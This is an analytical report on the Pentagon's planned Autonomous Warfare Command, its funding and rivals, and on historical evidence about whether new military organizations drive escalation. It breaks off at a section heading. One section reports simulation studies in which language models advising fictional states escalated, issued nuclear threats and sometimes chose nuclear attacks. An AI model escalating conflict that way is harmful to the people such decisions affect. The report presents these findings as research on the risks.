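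Having its own budget category has not protected Special Operations Command from shortages either. At an April 2026 hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), a senator quoted the command's former leader, General Bryan Fenton, on years of flat budgets and a 14 percent loss of buying power. The senator added that the Pentagon had not used all of a recent $1.6 billion increase as Congress intended.

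The robotics promotion tracks would partly meet Rosen's test. A specialist could build a career in unmanned systems, and there would be at least one four-star job. However, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would still run the promotion boards. That would not necessarily block specialists' careers, since Special Operations Command has had the same arrangement since 1987. But special operators could advance within their own units, while robotics officers may be scattered among units whose commanders know little about their work.

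### The November memo

Hegseth assigned a team to prepare the command. The team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army in heavy armor. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, became the team's chief executive, taking leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of unmanned systems for an elite unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

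On November 30 the two men sent senior officials a one-page memo with their deadlines, which Vincent describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026):

- **December 4, 2026:** send instructions to the whole military and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- **December 31, 2026:** consult Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and its other service-like authorities.
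- **January 7, 2027:** nominate the first permanent commander.
- **October 1, 2027:** reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Existing law already allows the president to establish combatant commands, and Section 917 refers to that power, although Vincent reports that a new command needs authorization in law. The Pentagon mainly needs Congress for the special authorities, the money and the Senate's confirmation of a four-star commander.

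Under the fallback, Hegseth could let the command use contracting powers he already holds and order the services to train robotics specialists. This would avoid a delay, but the command would not be bound by the conditions in the Senate bill, which include the $20 million limit, the restrictions on directing other commanders' forces and the yearly reports to Congress. A later secretary could also take back whatever Hegseth had delegated, which would make the command's position less secure.

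The timing of the defense bills makes the fallback more likely than it may sound. In early December negotiators were close to a final text of the 2027 NDAA, and it was still unclear whether Section 917 had survived. The memo allows until the end of December to discuss the command's powers with Congress, which may be too late for that bill. Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December, so the 2028 bill would probably be finished two months after the command is due to open.

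### What the mission statement covers

West and Strasiser wrote that the command's officially approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the armed forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities." The command is also supposed to help forces adapt, maintain combat power over time and win "the cost exchange." A military wins the cost exchange when its weapons cost less than the enemy's losses or defenses against them. For example, a $50,000 drone that forces an enemy to fire a $1 million missile wins the exchange even if the missile hits it.

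These goals all concern speed, quantity, endurance or cost. The mission statement does not mention reliability, hitting the right target or human control. Mission statements are short and military headquarters rarely include safety rules in them, so the omission is weak evidence of how the command will behave, but it is better evidence of how its leaders will be judged. A commander who has to show fast deliveries and low prices will have a reason to shorten tests, and Hegseth had already described testing as one of the obstacles to adopting AI.

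The statement also doesn't specify how autonomous the command's systems should be. "Unmanned" includes drones that a person steers by remote control, which raise far fewer questions about human judgment than weapons that choose their own targets. The command could fulfill this mission completely by buying mostly remote-controlled drones.

The command's mission statement also does not promise the decisive early attacks that champions of the first bomber forces promised. Its references to cheap weapons and lasting combat power suggest a long war in which each side tries to exhaust the other. If the command's doctrine stays close to the statement, the command will be less committed to striking first than the early air forces were. But it has no published doctrine yet, and it will face the same pressure as other new organizations to show that it can achieve something decisive.

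### Who would test the machines

Of Hegseth's announcement, the memo, the mission statement and Section 917, only Section 917 gives the command a clear duty to test anything. Under the bill, the commander would be the main authority for testing unmanned systems in realistic conditions, and could choose test ranges, write test plans and decide whether a system was effective and suitable for use. The Pentagon's usual definition of suitability includes safety and reliability, so the command would have some responsibility for both.

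A single testing authority could apply the same rules to similar drones and share lessons from one service's failures with the others. The command's testers would also be close to the people who use the equipment, as testers are in Ukraine.

The same commander would decide what kinds of systems the military needs, buy some of them, train people to use them and then judge whether they work. The services have a milder version of this conflict of interest, since each has an agency that tests what the service buys. The Pentagon's independent testing office would keep its power over programs on its oversight list, but it has lost most of its staff, and many cheap drones may never get on the list. The command could be the only organization that evaluates those drones.

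Under Section 917, the command would write standards for how people and machines work together, with advice from military medical officials, but the section sets no limits on when a commander may use an autonomous weapon. Limits come from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which would still apply, and from other parts of the Senate bill, which would require ways to shut systems down and records of near misses. The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon’s Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that critics fear the requirement for senior approval is a temporary safeguard that the speed of machine warfare could eliminate.

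The command's yearly reports to Congress would have to cover its staffing, careers, exercises, standards, spending and performance as a tester, but not accidents. Requiring the reports to also cover accidents, and any tests the command shortened or skipped, would be a small change to the bill and would tell Congress much more about safety.

### The argument from Ukraine

Hegseth's main argument is that war now changes too quickly for the Pentagon's usual way of buying weapons. Vincent reports that Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt," not the superiority of any one drone. He wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units and have operators work directly with engineers and companies.

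Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues for the Senate's version on related grounds. Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots* quotes him as saying that the command would standardize how all the armed forces use unmanned systems in combat. Replicator supports his concern because it left the choice of drones to the services.

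Ukraine's experience is better evidence for the goal than for the command, because much of the innovation came from outside Ukraine's separate drone force and daily combat showed units what worked. An American headquarters in peacetime would have to learn what works from exercises and tests. Hegseth's aim is also in some tension with Wicker's, because a unit that has to meet a common standard cannot change its equipment whenever it likes.

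South Korea founded a joint drone command in peacetime, which is closer to the American plan. It replaced the command after three years, partly to combine drone strikes with artillery and aircraft. The Senate bill avoids part of that problem by leaving control of most operations to regional commanders.

### A command built around a class of tools

The most organized opposition has come from supporters of the Air Force. In a June 30 letter, the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), a private group that promotes the Air Force and Space Force, asked senators to remove Section 917. AFA (2026) argues that developers of unmanned aircraft should work with developers of crewed aircraft, not with people building robot boats and ground vehicles. David Deptula, a retired general who heads the association's research institute, warned that a technology-specific command could separate autonomous systems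 from "the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight."

The association has an interest in the matter, since the Air Force would lose some influence over a growing share of military aviation. Responsible Statecraft also notes that weapons companies help fund Deptula's institute. The objection is much the same as the one armies and navies once made against separate air forces, which took aircraft away from the commanders who needed them.

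Section 917 addresses Deptula's point about command fairly well, because regional commanders would normally control the robots in their own areas, but it does not address the association's point about development. A drone that flies beside a fighter jet has to share the jet's radios, tactics and maintenance crews, and has little in common with a robot submarine. The Royal Navy's aircraft fell behind partly because the RAF bought them and trained many of their crews. The proposed command would leave more of this work to the services than the RAF did, so it would not necessarily repeat the problem, though the risk remains.

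Other critics object that most combatant commands are responsible for a region or a task, while this one would be responsible for a collection of tools. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which favors a less interventionist foreign policy, told Responsible Statecraft that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment and should be managed at the lowest levels. Strategic Command is a partial counterexample, because it is built largely around nuclear weapons. But few units have nuclear weapons and presidents want tight central control over them, whereas small drones are useful mainly because many units can have them.

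Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that the command "would act as a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems." This is the second route from organization to risk, and the Air Force's missile estimates show that it can happen. The companies that would gain are also close to the Pentagon's planning. In the speech announcing the command, Hegseth named Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes autonomous weapons, as the leaders of a study of future warfare (Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026)).

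Logan and others also see a new four-star headquarters as a strange way to reduce bureaucracy. The Pentagon had considered cutting combatant commands from 11 to 8, and Hegseth announced a 20 percent cut in generals and admirals in the same speech. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center added that a command would be hard to close because people would have a stake in keeping it. He also worries that troops who rely on robots will lose the skills to fight without them when an enemy jams or disables the machines.

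### Most of the money is missing

Nearly all the $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was supposed to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. According to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026), the money to start the command also depended on a reconciliation bill. On November 23, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" to pass one (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

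The ordinary spending bills would each provide less than a tenth of the request. The House committee's bill would give the group $1 billion (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*), and the Senate committee's would add $3 billion. Either amount would still be several times what the group had before.

The Senate's appropriators also spread their drone money across the services. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* explains that this is meant to keep drones a priority for the whole military. Spreading the money conflicts with the idea of a powerful central command. If the services hold the money, the new commander will have to persuade them to spend it, as the Pentagon's AI offices had to.

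The appropriators had broader reasons to distrust one-time money. They wrote in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense funds in the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. They also argued that companies will not build factories without steady orders. Steady orders are especially important for cheap drones, because forces use them up quickly and have to keep replacing them.

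Staffing the command may be as hard as funding it. Section 917 does not set a size for the command or add troops for it, so the services would have to fill the new jobs from their existing ranks. American units might resent losing their best drone crews, as Ukraine's brigades did.

### Rivals or partners

Several organizations already have a claim to part of the command's work. On June 29 Hegseth gave one Pentagon office authority over nearly all drone and counter-drone programs (Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*). By October the Pentagon had merged the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group into a new Task Force Autonomous Warfare, still inside Special Operations Command (*Hegseth Pushes Autonomy and Defense Investment at AUSA 2026* (2026)). Southern Command also has its own unit. If the new command absorbs the task force, Special Operations Command will lose the program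 that was supposed to bring it a huge increase in funding.

The services are organizing too. The Senate bill would require the Air Force and the Navy Department, which includes the Marine Corps, each to plan for putting one official in charge of most of its unmanned systems. Larger unmanned aircraft would be exempt. Stronger offices in the services could help the new command, because its staff would know whom to call and the component commands would have experienced people. But the offices could also help each service defend its own drones, software and contracts.

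The interservice school predicts the second result, and the services' separate targeting software is a recent example. The component commands do not settle the question, since every service has one under Cyber Command, which still struggled to get consistently trained people. Better evidence will be whether the services buy from a shared catalog, accept the command's test results and promote officers who have worked there. The first commander's background will be another clue, especially if the nominee has experience with unmanned systems and did not simply come from the service with the most to lose.

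## Whether separate organizations cause escalation and arms racing

The Autonomous Warfare Command has no record yet, so any forecast of its effects has to rest on what happened when armed forces reorganized around earlier technologies. That history offers some evidence that separate organizations can make an existing competition more expensive or more dangerous, and occasionally safer, but little evidence that they cause wars or arms races by themselves.

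The table compares the nine cases. It has eleven rows because two cases pair organizations from different countries.

| Case | Form | Who pushed for it | Doctrine before or after the organization | Main rival for resources | Strongest evidence on escalation or arms racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Air Force, 1918 | Separate service | Politicians, after raids on London | Before, but more extreme after | Army and Royal Navy | Exaggerated forecasts of bombing deaths made governments more cautious |
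| US Navy aviation, 1921 | Office inside a service | Naval officers who feared losing their aircraft | After | The Navy's battleships | Rehearsed surprise attacks without being independent |
| US Air Force, 1947 | Separate service | Army airmen and President Truman | Before | Navy | A war plan that other services thought excessive |
| Ballistic missiles, 1955–1961 | Rival programs in existing services | The services | No new organization | One another | High estimates of Soviet missiles; Polaris reduced the reward for striking first |
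| US Cyber Command, 2010 | Joint command | Defense secretary, then Congress | After its founding, just before its promotion | The services | No known operation has started a war |
| US Space Force, 2019 | Separate service | President Trump and House members | Before, but more explicit after | Air Force | Acknowledged weapons in orbit, which may predate it |
| China's Strategic Support Force, 2015–2024 | Force that trained and commanded its own units | Xi Jinping | Before | Unclear | Plans for early attack outlasted it |
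| Ukraine's drone force, 2024 | Separate branch | President Zelensky, building on frontline units | Before | Army brigades | Russia formed a similar branch, but for its own reasons too |
| South Korea's drone command, 2023–2026 | Joint command | President Yoon | Attack role set at its founding | The services' drone units | Secret flights over Pyongyang, on civilian orders |
| Pentagon AI offices, from 2017 | Central offices | Senior Pentagon civilians | None of their own | The services' software programs | Faster targeting in the Iran war; effect on escalation unknown |
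| Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for 2027 | Joint command with some service powers | Defense secretary and a Senate committee | None yet | The services and Special Operations Command | None yet |

### Do new organizations favor offense?

Most of the new organizations that had a doctrine favored attack, but their officers usually favored it before the organizations existed. American airmen, Chinese theorists of information warfare and the US Air Force's space planners all wanted early or offensive action before they had an organization of their own. The RAF is a partial exception. Trenchard already believed in attack, but he made greater claims for bombing as the army and navy tried to break up the RAF.

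The US Navy fits worst with the idea that making a branch separate causes it to favor striking first. Naval aviators came to favor striking first while still part of the Navy, so the weapon seems to have mattered more than which organization controlled it.

The founders of new military organizations probably do often champion attack, but it is doubtful that independence is the reason. Officers who think a weapon can win wars on its own are the most likely to campaign for a service built around it, so their belief may produce the organization rather than result from it.

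### Does rivalry exaggerate threats or correct them?

The missile gap is the best evidence that rivalry inflates threats, because the service with the most to gain usually gave the highest estimates, and later counts showed how wrong they were. The RAF's casualty forecasts are weaker evidence, because there is no forecast from a rival service to compare them with.

Ukraine is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that rivalry between military organizations inflates threats. Its drone force and army brigades compete intensely for pilots and equipment, but neither needs to exaggerate the threat from an enemy that attacks them every day. They have more reason to exaggerate their own results. Rivalry probably inflates threats mainly when evidence about the enemy is scarce, as it was for Soviet missiles before satellites and still is for foreign cyber forces. The claim deserves moderate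 confidence, because so much of its support comes from one well-documented episode.

Polaris shows that rivalry can also produce safer options, but not that it usually does. Coté's evidence is weaker for the later case of Trident II, and Thor and Jupiter, which came out of the same contest as Polaris, are clear counterexamples.

### Expertise and cooperation

Supporters of separate services often say separation builds expertise faster, and opponents say it weakens cooperation. The opponents have better evidence. The RAF neglected the aircraft that protected shipping, Ukrainian brigades lost crews they had trained, and China's regional commanders still do not control space or cyber units in peacetime.

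The RAF also fits the claim about expertise worst. It had been independent for 23 years when the Butt Report exposed its poor night bombing. The US Navy built its expertise without a new service, through realistic exercises and better careers for aviators. Strategic Air Command became highly skilled only after LeMay retrained its crews.

Careers and honest practice seem to matter more than separation, although a separate service is one way to provide those careers. We can be fairly confident that separation hurts cooperation, but much less confident that it speeds learning.

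### Threats and technology as common causes

A new force and an arms race could appear together even if neither caused the other. A rising threat could lead a government both to found a new force and to buy more weapons. A maturing technology could do the same without any change in the threat, because many armed forces would discover at about the same time that satellites or drones had become useful.

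Data on cyber forces help test how serious this problem is. Craig's *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities* examined 95 countries, counting each country in each year as one case. Governments created a military cyber unit in 9.8 percent of cases (19 of 194) where their country had suffered a known cyber incident in the previous three years, compared with 3.1 percent (32 of 1,041) where it had not.

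The rate was therefore roughly three times as high after a recent incident, which suggests that threats help to produce new organizations. But most of the 51 new units did not follow such an incident. Craig's simple comparison also cannot separate the effect of threat from that of wealth, because rich, well-connected countries attract more hackers, are better at noticing them and can more easily afford a cyber unit. And every country in the sample had been a victim at some point, so the data cannot show what governments do when nobody has ever attacked them.

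Blessing (2020), in *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, studied all 172 United Nations members with active armed forces. Seven had a cyber force in 2000, 10 in 2007 and 61 in 2018. Blessing then analyzed 89 organizational changes among 155 of these countries, from setting up a first unit to giving it a top-level command. Democracies and countries with more technical capacity, measured by indicators such as internet servers and patent applications, generally made these changes sooner.

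The number of armed conflicts a country was fighting was at most weakly associated with the pace of change, and their intensity was not clearly associated with it. Technology therefore looks like a stronger rival explanation than war. But armed conflict is a poor measure of the threat from hackers, so Blessing's result does not contradict Craig's.

Neither researcher measured whether the new forces made later crises worse. Their findings explain why simply comparing the years before and after a reorganization can mislead, but they do not show how much of an effect would remain after accounting for threat and technology.

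### Copying rivals or copying allies

If governments create new forces as part of an arms race, we would expect them to do so mainly in response to rivals. Blessing's statistical model cannot test this because it compares each country's cyber force with the worldwide mix of organizational forms, without distinguishing rivals from allies.

Using data from 2000 to 2018, Kostyuk (2024), in *Allies and diffusion of state military cybercapacity*, found that alliances explain the spread of military cyber capacity more consistently than threats do. Governments with the capacity help allies that lack it, because one member's weak networks can endanger the others. The allies accept because they prefer help to starting alone, and some also invest to reduce the risk that their partners will abandon them in other kinds of conflict. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024), in *Role of International Organizations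 and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion*, extend the argument from military forces to national cybersecurity strategies.

Blessing reports that the officials who planned Germany's cyber service, founded in 2017, consulted extensively with American and Israeli military personnel. By 2018, NATO's 29 members had 23 of the world's 61 cyber forces.

This evidence weakens the arms race explanation but doesn't rule it out. NATO members share an adversary, and Germany reorganized after Russia invaded Crimea and hackers linked to the Russian government broke into the German parliament's network. Asking an ally for help can be a response to a threat. Russian planners who saw most of NATO set up cyber forces may also have felt threatened, whether or not the members had copied one another.

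### The cost of changing an organization

In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz offers another reason that new organizations and changes in the balance of power may appear together. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it requires and how much a force must change its recruiting, training and doctrine to use it well. Governments that cannot meet these requirements may look for allies instead.

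Horowitz applies the theory to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Carriers require a lot of money and years of practice, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but it can require a group to change radically. Horowitz treats older terrorist groups as less flexible, but in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for international relations scholars, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli object that a group's size would be a better measure than its age. Their criticism concerns the terrorism case, but flexibility is hard to measure in any military.

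Creating a separate force is one way to make the organizational changes a new technology requires, because it spares an older service from having to transform itself. If so, governments will tend to create new forces around the most disruptive technologies, which may also be the ones most likely to alarm rivals. Disruptive technology would then be another shared cause of new organizations and arms races.

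The theory also suggests that technologies that are cheap and easy to absorb will spread quickly. Craig notes that military cyber units spread faster than nuclear weapons, battleships or aircraft carriers. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues, in a book described by The Signal (2025), that militaries imitate and counter new technology so fast that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. If Tattar is right, governments gain less than they expect from racing to organize around a technology first. They may still race if they believe the advantage will last.

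Blessing found that Horowitz's theory explained Estonia's cyber force well but little of the American one. Estonia took nine years to get from its first cyber force to an independent cyber command. The United States had far more money and skill but took 19 years, from 1998 to 2017. Blessing attributes the difference largely to size. Each American service had cyber units to protect, so a new command had to satisfy several competing interests, while Estonia's services had almost no stake in the mission.

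### A mostly American, mostly famous sample

Seven of the eleven rows in the comparison table concern the United States, which divides work between services and combatant commands in an unusual way. In Blessing's data, 33 of the 61 cyber forces in 2018 belonged to support branches such as military intelligence or communications, and only the Chinese and German forces were separate services. Conclusions about the choice between a service and a joint command may therefore have little relevance to most countries. The research has a similar bias, since Griffin points out that many recent studies depended on access that militaries, mostly Western ones, could withdraw.

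The well-known cases also probably make new organizations look more dangerous than they usually are. Historians know a great deal about the missile gap and the Pyongyang flights partly because both became scandals. A drone office that operated for ten years without scandal would leave no court records.

Studies of military innovation, by contrast, tend to cover successes. Grissom noted in his 2006 survey that scholars rarely studied reforms that made a military less effective. Rosen left mistaken innovations out of *Winning the Next War* because he had found no clear American examples.

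Kendrick Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, challenges that optimism, arguing that innovation is most likely to backfire when a military's commitments are growing while its resources shrink. Its leaders gamble on a radical new capability and give up older ones to free resources for it. In war they find that the new capability is not enough on its own and that the older skills are gone.

Kuo tests the argument with three comparisons:

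- British and German armored forces between the world wars, and how they then fought in North Africa.
- The US Navy's and US Air Force's preparations for strategic air warfare from 1945 to 1950, and how each service then performed in Korea.
- The US Army's redesign of its divisions, first for atomic war and then for a wider range of conflicts, between 1952 and 1965.

The British army innovated by building armored brigades almost entirely of tanks, and it expected these brigades to fight with little help from infantry or artillery. The Germans combined all three and did better in the desert.

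Kuo's three comparisons can show that innovation sometimes harms a military, but not how often. They also cover new ways of fighting, not the creation of separate organizations. The finding still matters for arms races, because a rival may spend heavily to match a reorganization that has weakened its opponent. It matters for crises too, because a government whose forces have lost their older skills may have fewer options for a limited response, which could push it toward a more drastic one.

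Closing separate organizations may be a better test of whether they cause escalation than opening them, because governments often create new ones just as a threat is growing. China's preference for early attack outlasted the Strategic Support Force, which suggests the force did not cause it. This evidence is weak because the same units moved to the successor forces and a doctrine can take years to change.

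A larger sample would help more. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a dataset on when every state adopted 31 weapons technologies, including combat helicopters and ballistic missiles. Researchers could add when countries founded air forces or missile forces, then compare countries that created a new service with those that adopted the same weapon in the same decade but did not. They would still need to account for how threatened each country was, but the comparison would include cases without escalation or arms races, which historians have had little reason to study.

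## How each form of organization could change the risks of military AI

AI is probably too widely useful for one military organization to own all of it, although small drones and robots may have enough in common to share a command. Each of the four organizational forms would bring different risks, but who tests an AI system and who can stop it probably matter more than the form. History supports parts of that judgment, but the rest is conjecture because there is little record of how military AI organizations behave in a crisis.

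### Whether AI is a domain

AI is a technology, not a setting in which forces fight, as land, sea and space are. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz argued that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. The same methods can steer a vehicle, sort images or help a commander plan. He expected AI's effect on military power to depend more on how armed forces used it than on the technology itself.

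*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes the comparison further. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it kept improving, had many different uses, and became far more valuable once people redesigned other things around it. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more later, when they gave each machine its own motor.

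Armed forces also took decades to adopt electricity, and its uses spread across many branches. From the 1870s to the First World War, they used it to light harbors against night attacks, fire ships' guns, connect headquarters and jam enemy radio. Russia used electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to keep up with Britain. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a general-purpose technology favors militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry, which a military cannot create by reorganizing.

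Armies and navies adopted electricity without founding a separate service for it, though some created specialist branches for particular uses, such as signals. That seems a better model for AI than a single owner, which would have a claim on nearly everything a military does. But electricity took about fifty years to transform manufacturing, while every US combatant command was using Maven within nine years of the project's start. These periods aren't directly comparable, because wide use is not the same as transformation, but governments may have less time to choose a form of organization for AI than they had for electricity.

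The word "AI" also causes trouble because it covers military systems with different risks. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide these systems into decision support, weapons, support for operations, and administration, and point out that a criticism of one kind may not apply to another. An officer who approves targets may trust software too much, and nobody can overrule a drone that loses its radio link and finishes an attack alone, but neither problem applies to a payroll program.

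Drones and robots are a narrower group than AI as a whole. Many depend on radio links, navigation software and cheap parts, and an enemy can jam or deceive them in similar ways. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that members of the Senate committee chose a joint command over creating a new service or leaving the work to existing organizations. An official cited the Replicator program and asked how the Pentagon would otherwise prepare such forces and deliver them to commanders "in a coherent way." The argument for a joint command is strongest for small machines that every service buys in large numbers. It is weaker for large unmanned aircraft, as the Air Force's supporters have argued.

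In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes a different domain, "decision-space," where forces would compete to shape an enemy's choices and act before it can respond. But commanders have always tried to do this on land, at sea and in the air, so the idea describes command better than a separate place to fight. Planners who treated it as a domain might come to value fast decisions for their own sake, although Annett also wants the Pentagon to measure how well commanders can control escalation.

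### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could influence which options a commander considers, whichever organization adopts them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of how such models behave. In each run, eight copies of the same model governed one fictional country each for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios.

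All five models escalated at first, and all built up their military strength even though they could have disarmed. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 percent (the researchers mistakenly give 256 percent). Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2.0's. They made up about 7 percent of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now far out of date, and the researchers had given some of the countries conflicting goals, which probably encouraged conflict.

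Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether ordinary users could make it less aggressive. When they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01, the average score fell by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. In a separate test at the original temperature, they told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, and the score fell by 57 percent, to 2.76. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

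In the experiment, a few words of instruction changed one small model's behavior considerably. But instructions could presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their goals, so a commander might decide that using such instructions would sacrifice too much. The form of organization affects who in the military writes the instructions and decides who may change them.

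Tests of more recent models have not settled the question. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. On an escalation scale that ran to 1,000, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The deadline games also had different stories, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

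GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule Payne had included to represent accidents and unauthorized acts. The rule occasionally replaced a player's action with a more severe one, which the opponent saw with no sign that it was an accident. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single multiple-choice questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country the model was advising, and put each question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

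A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or attack about three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real national policies. The researchers had no human answers for comparison. A fixed menu of answers can also make a model look less cooperative than it is. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

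These findings show that testers need to ask a model the same question many times, and to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. That much testing would be hard to finish in the 30 days that Hegseth's strategy allows between a model's public release and its military use. The findings don't show how a model would affect a real staff, whose members can ignore it.

### How officers treat AI advice

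Human approval protects against bad advice only if people are willing to reject it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this willingness with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar to the cadets in age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

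In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the advice was wrong and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting good advice in about 45 percent of trials. Rejecting good advice can also kill people, and Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes* as an example. Its crew disregarded correct information from its combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

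The results are encouraging about trained officers, but they don't prove that training made the difference. The public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice rounds against the public's 52 percent. Both groups also made a decision before seeing the advice, while an officer using targeting software may see its recommendation first.

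Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, so a label based on a poor test could mislead even careful officers. Kahn and colleagues also warn that official procedures could call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and better training for operators would not fix the problem.

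### What history suggests about each form

The table lists likely effects of each form. "Evidence" means something similar happened in at least one earlier case, although AI may turn out differently. "Conjecture" means the effect follows from incentives but has no good precedent.

| Form | Doctrine and speed of use | Threat estimates and budgets | Tests and incident reports | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
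| Existing services | AI serves current tasks first (evidence) | Competing estimates (evidence) | Different tests for similar systems (conjecture) | Rules vary between services (conjecture) |
| Central office | Spreads tools but does not direct their use (evidence) | May exaggerate the benefits of AI (conjecture) | Common standards with weak enforcement (evidence) | Writes rules but gives no orders in battle (evidence) |
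| Joint command | Faster and more uniform use (conjecture) | Asks for more of its own equipment (evidence) | May judge its own purchases (conjecture) | One commander answers for mistakes (conjecture) |
| Separate service | Claims a decisive role (mixed evidence) | Favors high estimates (evidence) | Strict procedures, but hidden failures (evidence) | Resists controls that might delay an attack (evidence) |

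### Existing services

Military services usually apply a new technology to work they already do, so AI would probably speed up current plans before it produced new ones. Speeding up current plans is not necessarily safer than making new ones. American naval aviators practiced surprise attacks as part of the Navy, and an air force that already planned to strike early could use AI to strike even earlier.

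Each service would also make its own estimates of foreign AI. During the missile gap, disagreement between the services gave officials a reason to doubt the highest figures. This may not work as well for AI, because the satellites that could eventually count Soviet launchers cannot count copies of a program or show how well it works. Services might disagree for years without anyone finding out who was right, and each could use the uncertainty to ask for money.

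Separate systems limit how far one bad update can spread, but the Navy might never hear about a fault that the Army has already found. In a joint operation, if Army software proposes a target and an Air Force plane attacks it, each service may assume that the other has checked the target. The services' separate targeting programs make this plausible, but there is no public evidence of how often it happens.

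### A central office

The Pentagon's AI offices had no combat doctrine to defend. Their success depended on commanders adopting their tools, so they had a reason to spread AI quickly. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an Army corps that, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell with more than 2,000. Needing fewer people is a good reason to adopt the software, but it also leaves far fewer people who might recognize a mistake. Nobody has published figures on whether errors increased.

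A central office does not own large forces, so it has less to gain from a frightening estimate than a service that wants hundreds of missiles. Its leaders could still overstate what AI can do, or how far ahead a rival is, to protect their budget. This is conjecture, and the services would have strong reasons to challenge any exaggeration.

A central office could help most with testing, because it can write one set of rules and compare results from every service. But the Pentagon's AI offices have lacked the power to enforce such rules, and the current one has a conflict of interest as a buyer because it runs Maven.

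The office could also set the standing instructions for language models across the military, which looks useful given Elbaum and Panter's results. But its instructions would reach every headquarters at once, whether they were cautious or careless. Because the office does not command forces, it might not learn how people were using a model until something had gone wrong.

### A joint command

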